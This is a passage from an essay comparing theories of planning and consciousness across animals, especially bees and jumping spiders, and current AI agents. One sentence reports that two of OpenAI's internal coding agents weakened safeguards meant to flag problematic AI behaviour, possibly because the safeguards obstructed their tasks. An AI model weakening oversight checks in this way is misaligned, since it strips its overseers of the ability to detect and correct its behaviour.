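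By 2021 Birch and colleagues were relying on a weaker claim, that nobody had shown all the components of unlimited associative learning together without awareness. That is true, but their 2020 prediction covered each component. Browning and Veit add that even a person who showed all of them unconsciously would not refute the theory, because that person's brain would still have the architecture for consciousness. This makes it harder for any experiment on people to count against the marker. Browning and Veit nonetheless think it highly likely that animals with unlimited associative learning are conscious, while Birch in 2019 called the link very tentative.

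### A learner that doesn't plan and a planner that doesn't learn

Jablonka and Ginsburg list "temporal depth" among their features, but they mean that experiences last for a while, not that the animal models the results of its possible actions. Two imaginary animals show how much the learning marker and the planning criterion can differ.

The first is a bird that links combinations of sights and sounds to the foods or dangers that followed them. It walks towards whatever attracts it most, and the attraction depends on the strength of the link and the bird's current need. It remembers a sound for several seconds, so it can link the sound to something that happens after a gap. Its links form chains, which allows second-order conditioning. When it has eaten enough seeds, everything it associates with seeds stops attracting it. At a fork it goes towards the more attractive sight and never represents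 what the other path would bring.

The other animal is a fish that hatches with a fixed model of one rock pool. Before it moves, it works out where each of three channels would take it at the current tide height and picks the best. It can't learn that a new combination of colour and smell means food.

| | The bird that learns | The fish that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and colleagues | Conscious | No verdict |
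| Friston's 2018 proposal | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Corcoran and colleagues (on cognition only) | Not cognitive | Cognitive |

The two views of consciousness contradict each other about the bird but not about the fish, because an animal that fails the learning tests could still be conscious. To refute Friston with the marker, someone would need to find a bird like this and have independent evidence that it was conscious.

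An animal that has unlimited associative learning but does not plan would be difficult to identify, because an experimenter could mistake its flexible learning for reasoning and conclude that it plans. Halina argues in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* that this kind of learning could explain success on the standard tests of causal reasoning in animals.

Birch and colleagues say that rational planning is fairly clearly dispensable for consciousness. For language, they cite people who lost it and later recalled having had experiences, and for mental imagery, they cite people with aphantasia, who can't form images at will. But people with aphantasia can plan a journey, so this evidence doesn't show that experience can occur in a creature that has never been able to plan.

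### Whether revaluation needs a model of consequences

Revaluation is the component closest to planning. A rat that stores only one number for each lever can't adjust its choices when it is full of pellets, because the number doesn't indicate what the lever delivers. To adjust, the rat needs some information about what follows what. Psychologists have often taken success on revaluation tests as a sign that an animal uses a model of consequences.

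An agent can also pass the test with less computation. Suppose a rat has explored a maze and stored how often each arm leads to each food. The left arm leads to pellets 80% of the time and sugar 20% of the time, and the right arm has the opposite odds. If pellets are worth 10 and sugar is worth 5, the left arm is worth 9 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) and the right arm 6. Once the rat is full of pellets, they are worth 0. The left arm is then worth 1 and the right arm 4, so the rat immediately switches to the right arm.

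This method is called the successor representation, and *Reward Bases* (2024) gives its general form:

*V*(*x*) = Σ *M*(*x*, *y*) *r*(*y*)

*V*(*x*) is the value of being in state *x*, *r*(*y*) is the immediate reward in state *y*, and *M*(*x*, *y*) is how often the agent can expect to visit *y* after *x*, with later visits counting for less. The agent learns *M* from experience and multiplies it by the current rewards, so it does not have to simulate a journey. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) describes a simulated agent of this kind that first wandered at random and was then placed at a location where it learned there was a reward. It could immediately take the shortest route there from a distant starting point.

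The method fails when the routes change instead of the rewards. Suppose the rat is hungry again, and experimenters swap what lies beyond the two arms, then let it discover this by starting it at the far end of each arm. The right arm is now worth 9, but the rat still goes left because its stored figures for the entrances haven't changed. A rat that worked through the maze step by step would combine what it already knew about the entrances with what it had just learned about the far ends, and go right. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes an experiment that presents people with both kinds of change, using sequences of three stimuli that end in a reward.

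Revaluation involves a model of consequences in a limited sense, since the animal must store what tends to follow. But it doesn't have to work out the results of each action when it chooses. The tests for unlimited associative learning involve changes in value but not in route, so passing them doesn't show that an animal can plan by combining steps.

Jablonka and Ginsburg seem to expect more of an animal that passes. In 2025 they wrote that passing the learning tests implies goal-directed behaviour, in which an animal represents an outcome as a goal and also represents the link between its action and that outcome. If that is right, the imaginary bird could not pass every test, because it learns about sights and sounds but does not represent what its actions achieve. An animal that passed would have the beginnings of temporal depth, and their view would be closer to Friston's than it first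 appears. A 2026 review of *The Four Realms of Existence* even credits them with the hypothesis that all model-based learning requires consciousness.

### Imagination as a later stage

Ginsburg and Jablonka rank planning well above minimal consciousness. In *The Futures of the Past*, Zacks, Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that full imagination, which enables planning, was a further major transition in the evolution of cognition. They look for its origins in episodic-like memory, an animal's ability to remember what happened, where and when. Jablonka and Ginsburg attribute imagination to some birds and mammals. In their account, a minimally conscious animal perceives and feels, but does not relive its past as past or imagine a future.

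This order fits the view that an animal can represent the result of pressing a lever long before it can imagine a situation it has never met. It also means that "planning" covers two abilities. The comparison that Corcoran and colleagues require might take only a second and need no vivid scene. If that comparison is enough for planning, some animals could plan without reaching the stage that Zacks and colleagues describe.

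Behaviour alone may not show which animals have reached it. KLI's *New Publication* (2026) summarises a paper in which Zacks and Jablonka conclude that behavioural tests have not been enough to establish how much animals imagine. They examine the evolution of the brain structures involved, including the rat's counterpart of the default mode network, a set of connected regions in the human brain.

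## Insects: evidence on planning and consciousness

Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might be capable of sentient but not intentional behaviour, in their technical senses of both words. Such a bee would choose between actions by what it expected to sense after each one, but could not aim for a state of the world several steps away. The suggestion could be wrong, because bees might rely only on reflexes and learned values, which would make them merely reactive, or they might pursue distant goals.

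Insects predict some results of their own movements. When a fruit fly turns left, everything it sees slides to the right. The fly's brain uses a copy of the command to turn, known as an efference copy, to cancel the slide it expects. Insects also predict how other things will move. In dragonflies, neurons that detect small targets respond more strongly where the target is about to be. Klein and Barron (2025), in *Phenomenal interface theory*, describe both abilities and think insects can use them to plan. But neither prediction requires the insect to consider an action it might not take, because the fly predicts the result of a turn it is already making and the dragonfly's neurons predict the path of its prey.

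### Whether bees have a map

A foraging bee can fly a winding route and then head straight home. It does this by path integration, keeping a running total of the distance it has covered in each direction. If it flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north, home is 500 metres away, roughly to the south-west. If someone then carries the bee 200 metres east in a dark box and releases it, it still tends to fly 500 metres in that direction and ends up 200 metres east of the hive.

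Klein and Barron note that insects can also remember these totals. A bee that remembers the direction and distance from the hive to each of two flower patches could subtract one from the other and fly directly between them, even if it had never flown that route. Taking a new short cut is therefore not enough to show that a bee has a map.

In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues argued that honeybees have a map-like memory. They caught bees, released them at unexpected places and followed them by radar. The bees first flew the course that would have been right if nobody had moved them, then searched for a while, and finally flew to the hive, either directly or by way of a feeder. In a 2014 experiment, bees still got home after an anaesthetic had shifted their internal clocks, which they need to steer by the sun. Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that the bees could have used the skyline. A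 bee that remembers how the horizon looks from familiar places can move in whatever direction makes the present view more like a remembered one.

Resolving this dispute would not show whether bees plan, because a bee could have a map and still always fly towards the place that attracted it most, or could compare two remembered distances before setting off without having a map. The flights by way of the feeder are the most suggestive evidence of planning, because those bees had two destinations available, but they may have been hungrier than the others.

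### Bees that roll balls

Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Data from: Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, tested whether bumblebees could learn to move a ball to a target for sugar water. Some bees watched a trained bee or a model bee do it. Others saw the ball move, pulled by a hidden magnet, or saw no demonstration. The bees that watched a real or model bee learned the task most efficiently.

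The demonstrators moved the ball farthest from the target, but the observers usually chose the nearest one, even when it was a different colour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017), bees that had seen the model push a ball forwards preferred to pull it backwards.

An observer that compared the balls would choose the nearest because moving it takes less work. But a bee that had learned only that balls and the target are associated with sugar might head for the target and grab the first ball it found there. In Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal, then do it better*, the bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson points out that bees already drag nest material backwards, so pulling a ball that way may not be an invention.

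Bumblebees can learn to pull a string to bring a flower within reach, and they prefer a continuous string to one with a gap. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* tested whether they understand that the string must be connected. When the researchers restricted the bees' view of the string during training, fewer bees chose the connected strings. When the connected strings were coiled, the bees could not tell them from the broken ones. The researchers concluded that bees match what they see to a remembered image and do not understand how the string works.

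A June 2026 study by Akshaye Bhambore, Olli Loukola and four colleagues is harder to explain away. They adapted an experiment from more than a century ago, in which the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had chimpanzees stack boxes to reach a banana. Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* describes an arena 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, where a bumblebee could walk but not fly. The bees first explored a blue flower that held sugar water on the floor, with a foam ball nearby. Next, the ball covered the flower, and the bees pushed it away to drink. In the test, the flower was on the ceiling above one of four pits, and a bee had to roll the ball into that pit and climb onto it to reach the flower.

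Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* reports that 16 of the 22 bees with this experience succeeded. Bees that had encountered the flower but not the ball failed, as did bees that had encountered neither. A few bees hung from the ceiling and tried to drink without using the ball, which the researchers did not count as success.

Bumblebees often roll balls without any reward, so some might have put the ball in the right place by accident. Loukola raises this possibility in NPR's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps and elephants* (2026). It is hard to rule out in the first test, because each bee had up to 15 minutes to move the ball. The team therefore put up barriers that hid the flower from the ball's starting point, and about 80% of a new group of bees still succeeded.

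In the last experiment, the bees saw the flower above one of two compartments. The researchers then hid both compartments from view at the ball's starting point. According to Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates*, 23 of 30 bees rolled the ball into the correct compartment, 16 of them directly. If the bees were guessing, 23 or more would choose correctly in about one in 380 experiments.

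This is good evidence that the bees remembered where the flower was and took the ball there, but weaker evidence that they did so to stand on it. The final trials ended when the ball entered a compartment, so the bees did not have to climb. Bhambore and colleagues' *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) also records that the bees could inspect the compartments before moving the ball. A bee might have returned to the place it associated with sugar and brought along an object it also associated with sugar.

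The bees' earlier experience makes this explanation more plausible. In University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, Bhambore says that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball", but they had already earned sugar by pushing it off the flower. Testing bees that had met the flower and a harmless ball, but had never earned anything by moving the ball, would help. But the bees had learned to move the ball away from the flower, and the test required the opposite, which a simple habit of pushing would not have produced.

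Bhambore next wants to find out whether bees can choose a useful object over a useless one. Suppose a bee had a choice between a large ball and one too small to bring the flower within reach. If a bee that had never climbed on a ball chose the large one before trying either, that would suggest it had predicted what each would lead to.

If the bees aimed to get the ball under the flower and worked out how to do it, their behaviour was intentional by Friston and colleagues' definition, and insects belong in a higher grade than the one suggested. Insects may instead belong in a lower grade if the bees combined two associations with a memory for places. The experiment gives no particular support to the suggested grade itself.

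### Spiders that take detours

Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* are not insects, but they are a useful comparison because they also have very small brains. They hunt other spiders, often by taking long detours. In the experiment that critics of plant intelligence cite, the spiders usually chose the route that led to prey they could no longer see.

Work on *Portia* in the 1990s by Michael Tarsitano and colleagues suggests how the spider might do this. Its sharp vision covers only a narrow area, so it has to scan a scene piece by piece. Its eyes tend to follow a horizontal path away from the prey and turn back when they reach a gap. The spider could then walk towards the start of whichever path its eyes had followed without a break.

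This rule is simple, but the spider uses it to choose a route before trying either one. It resembles the backward induction in Friston and colleagues' simulations, since the spider starts from the goal and eliminates dead ends. The spider can follow the rule without imagining the walk or estimating how good each outcome would be, so it may not be fully comparing actions. But the apparatus was new to the spiders, so a learned habit is an unlikely explanation. Their route choice seems to be better evidence of planning than any so far from bees.

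### Heat, sugar and injury

Evidence about feeling comes from different experiments. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bees would put up with harmful heat to get better food. Each bee had four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two, marked with a different colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. After the bees had fed from all four, the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C.

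When all the feeders held 40% sugar, heating reduced the share of feeding at the heated ones from 50% to 30%. But bees whose cool feeders held weaker sugar used the heated ones more. By the end, the bees were also less than half as likely to land without feeding, which suggests they had learned to choose by colour or position without testing the heat each time. The decision therefore involved memory and was not just a reflex on contact.

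Gibbons and colleagues say that this is consistent with pain but does not formally prove it. A bee that learned a single number for each colour could produce the same pattern. Suppose a feeder's value is its sugar percentage, minus 15 if it is hot. The hot feeders, with 40% sugar, are then worth 25, which is more than cool feeders with 10% or 20% sugar but less than those with 30% or 40%. If its choices were slightly random, a bee that stored only these values would shift gradually from hot feeders to cool ones as the cool ones became sweeter, as the real bees did.

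Researchers also disagree about why such trade-offs would involve feeling. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton describe pleasant and unpleasant feeling as a "common currency" for making decisions. On this view, feeling is for decisions such as weighing heat against sugar. Solms thinks that animals need feelings because they can't add up their needs on a single scale. The experiment fits a single scale well, so it supports the first view more. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* adds that a common currency could explain choices even if not every choice involves conscious pleasure.

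Bumblebees also tend their injuries. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, touched one antenna of each bee with a hot probe. For the next two minutes, the bees groomed that antenna more than the other, and more than bees did after a touch from an unheated probe. This shows that a bee can locate an injury and respond to it. But a frog whose brain has been cut off from its spinal cord can still wipe an irritant from its skin, so an animal can make a well-aimed response without feeling anything.

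### Play and optimism

In 2022 Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave bumblebees small balls near their nest. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the bees kept coming back to roll the balls, although they got no sugar for it. Bees soon stop visiting an empty flower, but these bees rolled the balls more as time went on, and young bees did it more than older ones. Chittka and colleagues conclude that the bees enjoyed rolling the balls.

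The bees seem to have found rolling rewarding, if "rewarding" means that doing it made them do it more. Natural selection could favour young insects that practise handling objects, and it could encourage this practice by making the activity reinforce itself. Enjoyment might be how this reinforcement works in bees, as it presumably is in children, but the experiment doesn't show that.

Bees can also behave as though they were optimistic. In a 2016 experiment, bees learned that a blue target meant sugar water and a green one did not. Bees that had just had an unexpected drop of sugar then approached a turquoise target faster than bees that had not. The effect depends on dopamine, which is also involved in reward in mammals. Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa, in *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, reply that the sugar may simply have increased the bees' appetite. Chittka and colleagues object that motivation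 is a mental state too. Their objection is fair if motivation means consciously wanting something, but an increased tendency to approach food need not be conscious.

Animals that can't escape repeated shocks often stop trying, even after escape becomes possible. This looks like despair, but researchers have produced it in headless cockroaches, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring feelings from behaviour. Chittka and colleagues reply that antidepressants relieve the condition in some intact insects and would be unlikely to do so in an animal whose brain was disconnected. Similar behaviour may therefore have more than one cause, and the brain may contribute to it in intact insects, though that contribution could still involve no feeling.

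### What bees can learn

Bees do well on several of the tests for unlimited associative learning. Honeybees can learn about combinations of smells, such as that two smells each signal sugar but the two together do not. They have also passed tests of trace conditioning and second-order conditioning. In a 2013 experiment by Erika Dawson and colleagues, bumblebees that had learned to associate other bees with sugar then preferred flowers of a colour they had seen bees sitting on. A bee can therefore learn from watching others through a chain of associations, without understanding what they are doing.

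The evidence on revaluation is weaker. Insects can learn that a signal's meaning has changed, according to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods and Might Pain Bite Back?*, but they do this by experiencing the new outcome. Klein and Barron report that smells associated with food attract fruit flies only when the flies are hungry, but hunger could make all food smells more attractive. A better test would be to let a bee eat its fill of one of two foods and then check whether it avoids only the flower that signalled that food.

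Chittka and colleagues deny that basic associative learning is enough to diagnose consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka would agree, since their marker requires much more. Bees seem close to meeting its requirements, but the evidence comes from separate experiments on different species. Chittka and colleagues also want their own list of indicators, which includes trace conditioning, tested in a single species.

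Honeybees may be able to judge how likely they are to be right. In a 2013 study by Perry and Barron, bees got sugar for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a mistake, and could leave without choosing. They left more often when the choice was difficult, which improved their success rate, and they carried this strategy over to a new task. If they were estimating their own confidence, they would have some of what Deane's theory of consciousness requires. But they might instead have learned that certain kinds of display often lead to quinine.

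### The argument from the midbrain

Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, do not rely on any of this behaviour. Their argument is about the structure of the brain, and Birch, in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain combines information from the senses into a model of the moving animal in its surroundings. Following Merker, they hold that this is enough for experience, even without a cortex.
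2. In insects, a region called the central complex, together with related structures, does the same job.
3. Insects therefore have experiences too.

Many critics reject the first premise, and the children Merker relies on did have some cortex left. Mallatt and a co-author, who are mostly sympathetic, also think the argument's weaknesses lie in Merker's more controversial ideas. Key, Arlinghaus and Browman rejected the whole approach in a 2016 letter, *Insects cannot tell us anything about subjective experience or the origin of consciousness*.

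In 2025 Klein and Barron wrote that their earlier work had relied on a loose generalisation of Merker's claims, and they offered a more exact account of what the two kinds of brain have in common. A bee has to collect nectar and pollen, save energy and avoid predators, and it can't always combine these aims into one score. For example, suppose a colony urgently needs at least one unit each of nectar and pollen, and a bee can make one of three trips:

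| Trip | Nectar | Pollen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

Only trip C meets both needs, but a bee that gives nectar and pollen fixed weights will never choose it. If the weights add up to 1, C always scores 2, while the better of A and B always scores at least 3.

Klein and Barron propose that the insect brain handles such problems with a "phenomenal interface". This combines what the insect senses, the state of its body and what it has learned about the value of things, and assigns several values to each possible action. Another process then selects the action. The interface therefore represents the world from the insect's position and in terms of what matters to the insect, which Klein and Barron take to be the basis of a point of view.

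They openly assume that activity in certain brain structures is sufficient for consciousness, and they don't claim to explain why. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who worked out how genes are linked on chromosomes before anyone knew how chromosomes carried heredity. The comparison is helpful, but Morgan could check his assumption by breeding flies and counting their offspring, whereas nobody has a similar check for whether an insect has experiences. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, says that no available empirical method can answer the question.

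Another difficulty is deciding how similar two brains must be. Klein and Barron exclude cleaning robots because, although they may move around and keep track of where they are, they don't do so in the right way. They exclude the nematode *C. elegans* because its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another. But an insect's circuits are also very different from a vertebrate's, and Klein and Barron say that the exact process the two are supposed to share is still unknown. Until someone identifies it, it is hard to tell whether insects should be grouped with vertebrates or with robots.

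### A realistic possibility

In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. They claimed strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only "a realistic possibility" of it in other vertebrates and in many invertebrates, "including, at minimum, cephalopod molluscs, decapod crustaceans and insects". Someone could sign this while thinking insects are probably not conscious. The declaration doesn't depend on any one theory of consciousness. Klein and Barron think this is appropriate for deciding which animals might be conscious, but that it doesn't explain how or why an insect would be.

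Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, argues that phenomenal consciousness evolved late and that most animal species lack it. His model is blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the cortex respond accurately to things they say they can't see. Perhaps a bee's whole life is like this. Chittka and colleagues reply that if insects can learn, avoid danger and solve problems without consciousness, it is hard to say what consciousness does for us. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks those abilities require consciousness. It has less force against Humphrey, who thinks the benefit comes from having a conscious self.

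More specific evidence may come from how insect brains respond to surprises. Unconscious people still respond to a single odd tone, but researchers link awareness to responding when a longer pattern breaks, such as when four identical tones play after many sets in which the fourth tone was different. Researchers have tested fruit flies only with the simpler kind of surprise. If flies responded to a break in the longer pattern, that would suggest they track regularities on more than one timescale, and would be at least indirect evidence of awareness.

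### Where the criteria place a bee

The criteria in the earlier sections use different parts of this evidence:

| Criterion | What it requires | A bee, on present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corcoran and colleagues (cognition only) | Comparing possible actions | Possibly cognitive; the ball experiments are suggestive |
| Friston's 2018 proposal | A model of the results of its own actions | Possibly conscious, for the same reason |
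| Solms | Ranking separate needs by feeling when reflexes fail | Unclear; the heat and sugar experiment fits a single scale |
| Birch and colleagues | Unlimited associative learning | Probably conscious if one species passes all the tests; no verdict if it fails |
| Klein and Barron | A phenomenal interface | Conscious |

The sharpest disagreement is between Klein and Barron on one side and Friston and colleagues on the other. The interface produces values for actions, which Klein and Barron call Q-values, after Q-learning. Friston and colleagues class Q-learning as reactive because it does not predict results. A bee could therefore have the processing that Klein and Barron consider sufficient for experience and still belong in the same grade as a thermostat.

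Klein and Barron also think that insects predict the results of their actions, so they might not accept that such a bee exists. But their theory leaves the final choice of action to a later process, and their account of the interface doesn't require the bee to simulate alternatives. If experiments showed that bees never compare possible actions, Friston would have to conclude that bees are not conscious, but Klein and Barron could still conclude that they are, as could anyone who relied on the learning tests.

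## Current AI agents: planning without bodily needs

The AI agents that companies use in late 2026 can plan several hours of work, but they don't have to feed themselves, keep warm or stay alive. A bee does have to maintain its energy reserve, though it isn't clear that it compares possible actions.

Most of these agents have two parts. One is a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and then trained further, partly by reward. The other is a program called a harness, which passes the model's output to tools such as a code editor and returns the results to the model. An agent asked to find out why a website is slow might read the code, list three possible causes, start with the one that is easiest to check, and change its plan if the test finds nothing wrong.

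OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents do the company's own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

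### Which grade the agents belong in

Corcoran and colleagues' criterion requires only that an agent compares possible actions, not that it has vivid images or keeps an accurate written record. We can test for this through behaviour, as we would in a pea or a rat, so we don't have to rely on the agent's written reasoning, which a sceptic could say only resembles human planning and may not determine its choice. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and then reads in a separate file that the folder contains the only copy of some data. If it copies the data before deleting the folder, it has combined two facts to predict a result it has never experienced. A learned association might explain one such case, but it is a poor explanation of hours of successful work on an unfamiliar program.

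These agents seem at first to belong in the lowest grade as Friston and colleagues define it. Their reactive category includes Q-learning, even when a neural network replaces the table of values. A language model also turns its present input into a score for each possible next word, and reinforcement learning has adjusted those scores.

Q-learning is reactive because nothing between the situation and the action represents what the action will lead to. Producing an action for each situation isn't enough to make an agent reactive, since a chess program that searches ten moves ahead also produces a move for each position. If an agent writes that deleting a folder would lose the data, and this sentence changes what it does next, then the sentence represents the result of the action. Grading the agent by how it picks a single word would miss this, just as grading a rat by how one of its neurons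 fires would miss what the rat can predict.

Behaviour is intentional, in the technical sense, if it aims at a hidden state that may be many steps away. A working website is such a state, since the agent has to infer from tests whether the site works. The agent's behaviour therefore puts it in the highest grade, where Friston and colleagues tentatively put mammals. It doesn't qualify under a strict reading of their formulas, because nobody has shown that a language model calculates expected free energy, though nobody has shown that a mammal does either. An agent that plans in language and uses human-made tools would also be at the top of Dennett's tower, with the Gregorian creatures.

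### What the agents have instead of homeostasis

Even the simplest creature in Corcoran and colleagues' ranking has a fixed expectation of plentiful nutrients, and a real bacterium would die if it went without them for long enough. A language-model agent has no variable like nutrient level, and the model is unchanged if the agent fails to fix the website.

The training objective is not a substitute for bodily needs, because the agent doesn't regulate it. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors or increase its reward. This resembles keeping a variable within bounds, but the algorithm does the adjusting, and it has usually finished before anyone uses the agent. The objective is more like reproductive success in evolution. Natural selection favoured yeast that prepared for damaging oxygen compounds, but a yeast cell doesn't keep track of how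 many descendants it will have. Likewise, an agent working on a website doesn't keep track of its training objective.

A budget is a closer match to a bodily need. An agent may have a limit on how much text it can process or how much money it can spend, and it can plan around the limit by running tests that use little of the budget before those that use more. Like a forager's reserve, the budget falls as the agent works, and the work stops when it runs out. But running out leaves the model intact, and someone can start it again with a new budget. In this respect the agent is more like Nave's control centre for the electricity grid than like a bacterium.

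A robot can have something even closer to a bodily need. A delivery robot shows homeostasis if it returns to its charger whenever its battery falls to 20%, and allostasis if it also charges fully before a long trip. Solms and colleagues quote Seth as accepting that robots could have "real though non-biological forms" of both. But a flat battery does no lasting harm, and having a battery doesn't distinguish the delivery robot from a simpler machine such as a robot vacuum cleaner.

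A rule about charging need not affect anything else the robot does, whereas hunger changes what an animal notices, what it learns and which risks it takes. A language model could plan deliveries while a separate circuit sent the robot back to the charger. The robot would then have both planning and homeostasis, but neither would much affect the other. Some researchers are designing agents whose needs drive their plans, but the agents in OpenAI's figures don't work this way.

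### Whether the agents' goals are their own

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts organisms, which have needs and goals from the outset, with AI systems, which usually have goals imposed on them later. Pezzulo and Levin add that people direct an AI system's learning even when it looks automatic, since researchers select the data, define the tasks and often design the rewards. They think autonomy is hard to build into a system afterwards, though they accept that newer training methods and harnesses are beginning to provide some of it.

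Animals didn't choose their goals either. The forager's hunger came from evolution, just as the agent's tendency to do what users ask came from its developers. If a goal is external whenever it came from something else, no animal has goals of its own.

What the goal is about seems to matter more. Hunger concerns the animal's own condition, while an agent fixing a slow website is working on someone else's problem. Hunger also returns whatever the animal has been doing, but a user can replace an agent's task with the opposite one in a sentence. Some animals do act against their own survival. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend her colony usually dies, although she too had to eat to survive until then.

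Solms and colleagues describe the difference as one of stakes. If a language model invents a false answer, its survival doesn't depend on the mistake. Developers do withdraw models that often make mistakes, so a model's survival depends on its answers over the long run, but this is again more like natural selection than like hunger. For withdrawal to work like hunger, the agent would have to keep track of how close it was to being withdrawn and act to prevent it.

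An agent can get its goals from outside and still disobey. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent could do this out of self-interest, or because the safeguard obstructed its assigned task. We would have better evidence that an agent had a goal of its own if it pursued the same purpose in unrelated tasks and neither its instructions nor its training explained why.

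### Learning from text and learning from action

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues argue in *Generating meaning* (2024) that passive learning leaves AI without real understanding. They accept that language models and brains share an important feature, the use of generative models. But an organism learns its model by acting and predicting what it will sense as a result, so it constantly tests the model against the world. They argue that this testing is essential for genuine understanding. According to the paper's highlights, which appear in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), this testing also gives organisms "a sense of mattering".

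An agent can learn things by acting that it can't learn by watching. Suppose a child notices that the needle of a barometer drops before every storm. Watching alone won't show whether the needle causes the storms. If the child pushes the needle down and the sky stays clear, the child learns that it doesn't.

Language models learn partly from text that records what happened when people did something, such as scientific papers, repair manuals and complaints about failed recipes. A model can therefore learn a lot about the results of actions without having acted. But it can't check a doubtful report during this kind of training, and text leaves out much of what people learn by handling things, such as how hard to grip an egg.

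*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) treats a language model's passivity as mostly a matter of degree. A language model's outputs affect the world when people follow its plans, publish its text or connect it to other software, and some of the results end up in the text that trains later models. Kulveit and colleagues thought language models mainly lacked a fast loop from action back to perception, because developers trained a new model only about once a year. They expected commercial pressure to tighten the loop.

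They also give an example of why the loop would matter. A person sees only the pictures from dozens of security cameras and wants to know which of the people on screen they are. The person could look for someone with the right hair colour, but it would be much easier to wave a hand and see who waves. Similarly, a model that saw the results of its own actions should find it easier to distinguish itself from its surroundings.

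AI agents have since closed part of this loop. A coding agent changes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, often within a minute. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents with physical bodies from "offline" AI by their closed loop of perception and action, but a coding agent also has such a loop with a computer. Agents still learn differently from animals. A rat's brain changes as it explores a maze, whereas an agent usually records what it finds in notes and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Pezzulo and Levin say that continual learning like that of animals is still hard to achieve.

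The 2026 paper by Pezzulo and colleagues puts more weight on the order in which abilities develop. A toddler drops cups before learning the word "fragile", so the word gets its meaning from experience. Many robots learn in the reverse order, because engineers start with a language model and then add vision and movement. The paper's claims are more cautious than its title might suggest. It leaves open whether passive training will reach a fundamental limit, and says that active and passive learners may even arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

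This caution seems right. If understanding means being able to predict the effects of actions and plan accordingly, agents that complete half a day's research work are strong evidence that mostly passive early training can provide a lot of it, at least for work on a computer. They are much weaker evidence that such training can do the same for robots that handle cups. They also don't show that anything matters to the agent, because an agent can correctly predict that a cup will break without the breakage being good or bad for it.

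### Whether higher grades need lower ones

The rankings in this literature usually present planning as built on simpler kinds of control. This is well supported as a claim about evolution. Animals regulated their bodies long before they compared routes, and Pezzulo and colleagues describe how evolution may have reused older circuits for newer purposes. The hippocampal system that helps a rat navigate also responds to pitch when the rat has to release a lever at the right note. Related activity appears in people when they compare fictional characters by competence and popularity.

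To say that planning requires the simpler kinds of control is a further claim. People could walk before they could drive, but a self-driving car drives without being able to walk. AI agents seem to plan without homeostasis, and if they do, homeostasis isn't necessary for planning.

A defender of the necessity claim could object that AI agents aren't an independent test of it, because they learned to plan largely from text written by people who planned around their bodily needs. Homeostasis might then be necessary somewhere in the history of every planner, even if the planner itself doesn't have it.

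This is a good objection to relying on language models alone, but simpler agents avoid it. The simulated agent that Friston and colleagues put in a maze planned its route without a metabolism or any human text to learn from. It needed preferences, which its programmers supplied, but these didn't concern its own survival. If being built by human engineers with bodies counts as homeostasis in its history, no machine could be evidence against the claim.

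AI agents have no body for their models to represent, but they probably have something like the hierarchical depth found in the lower grades. Corcoran and colleagues' hierarchical creature needs nutrient and also has slower levels in its model. An agent that works on a program for hours likewise has to keep track of the current line, the current bug and the overall project, which change at very different speeds.

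Homeostasis could still be necessary for subjectivity, even if planning doesn't require it. *TEVSER*, a theory of how systems represent themselves, treats language models as upper layers that are "detached from the lower levels". It concludes that they have intelligence without subjectivity, because they lack a unified representation of the self that keeps the system within its limits. The success of AI agents at research doesn't count against this view. Evidence against it would have to show that an agent without needs had experiences, and nobody has such evidence.

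### At the top, off the scale or on a grid

Current agents could be placed at the top of the scale. If a ranking measures how well an agent can work out the consequences of its actions, it shouldn't matter that the agent doesn't eat. This fits Friston and colleagues' account of behaviour, which classes simulated agents and animals by the same definitions. But a top placement also suggests that an agent can do whatever agents in the lower grades can, and a language-model agent can't keep itself intact in changing conditions as a bacterium does.

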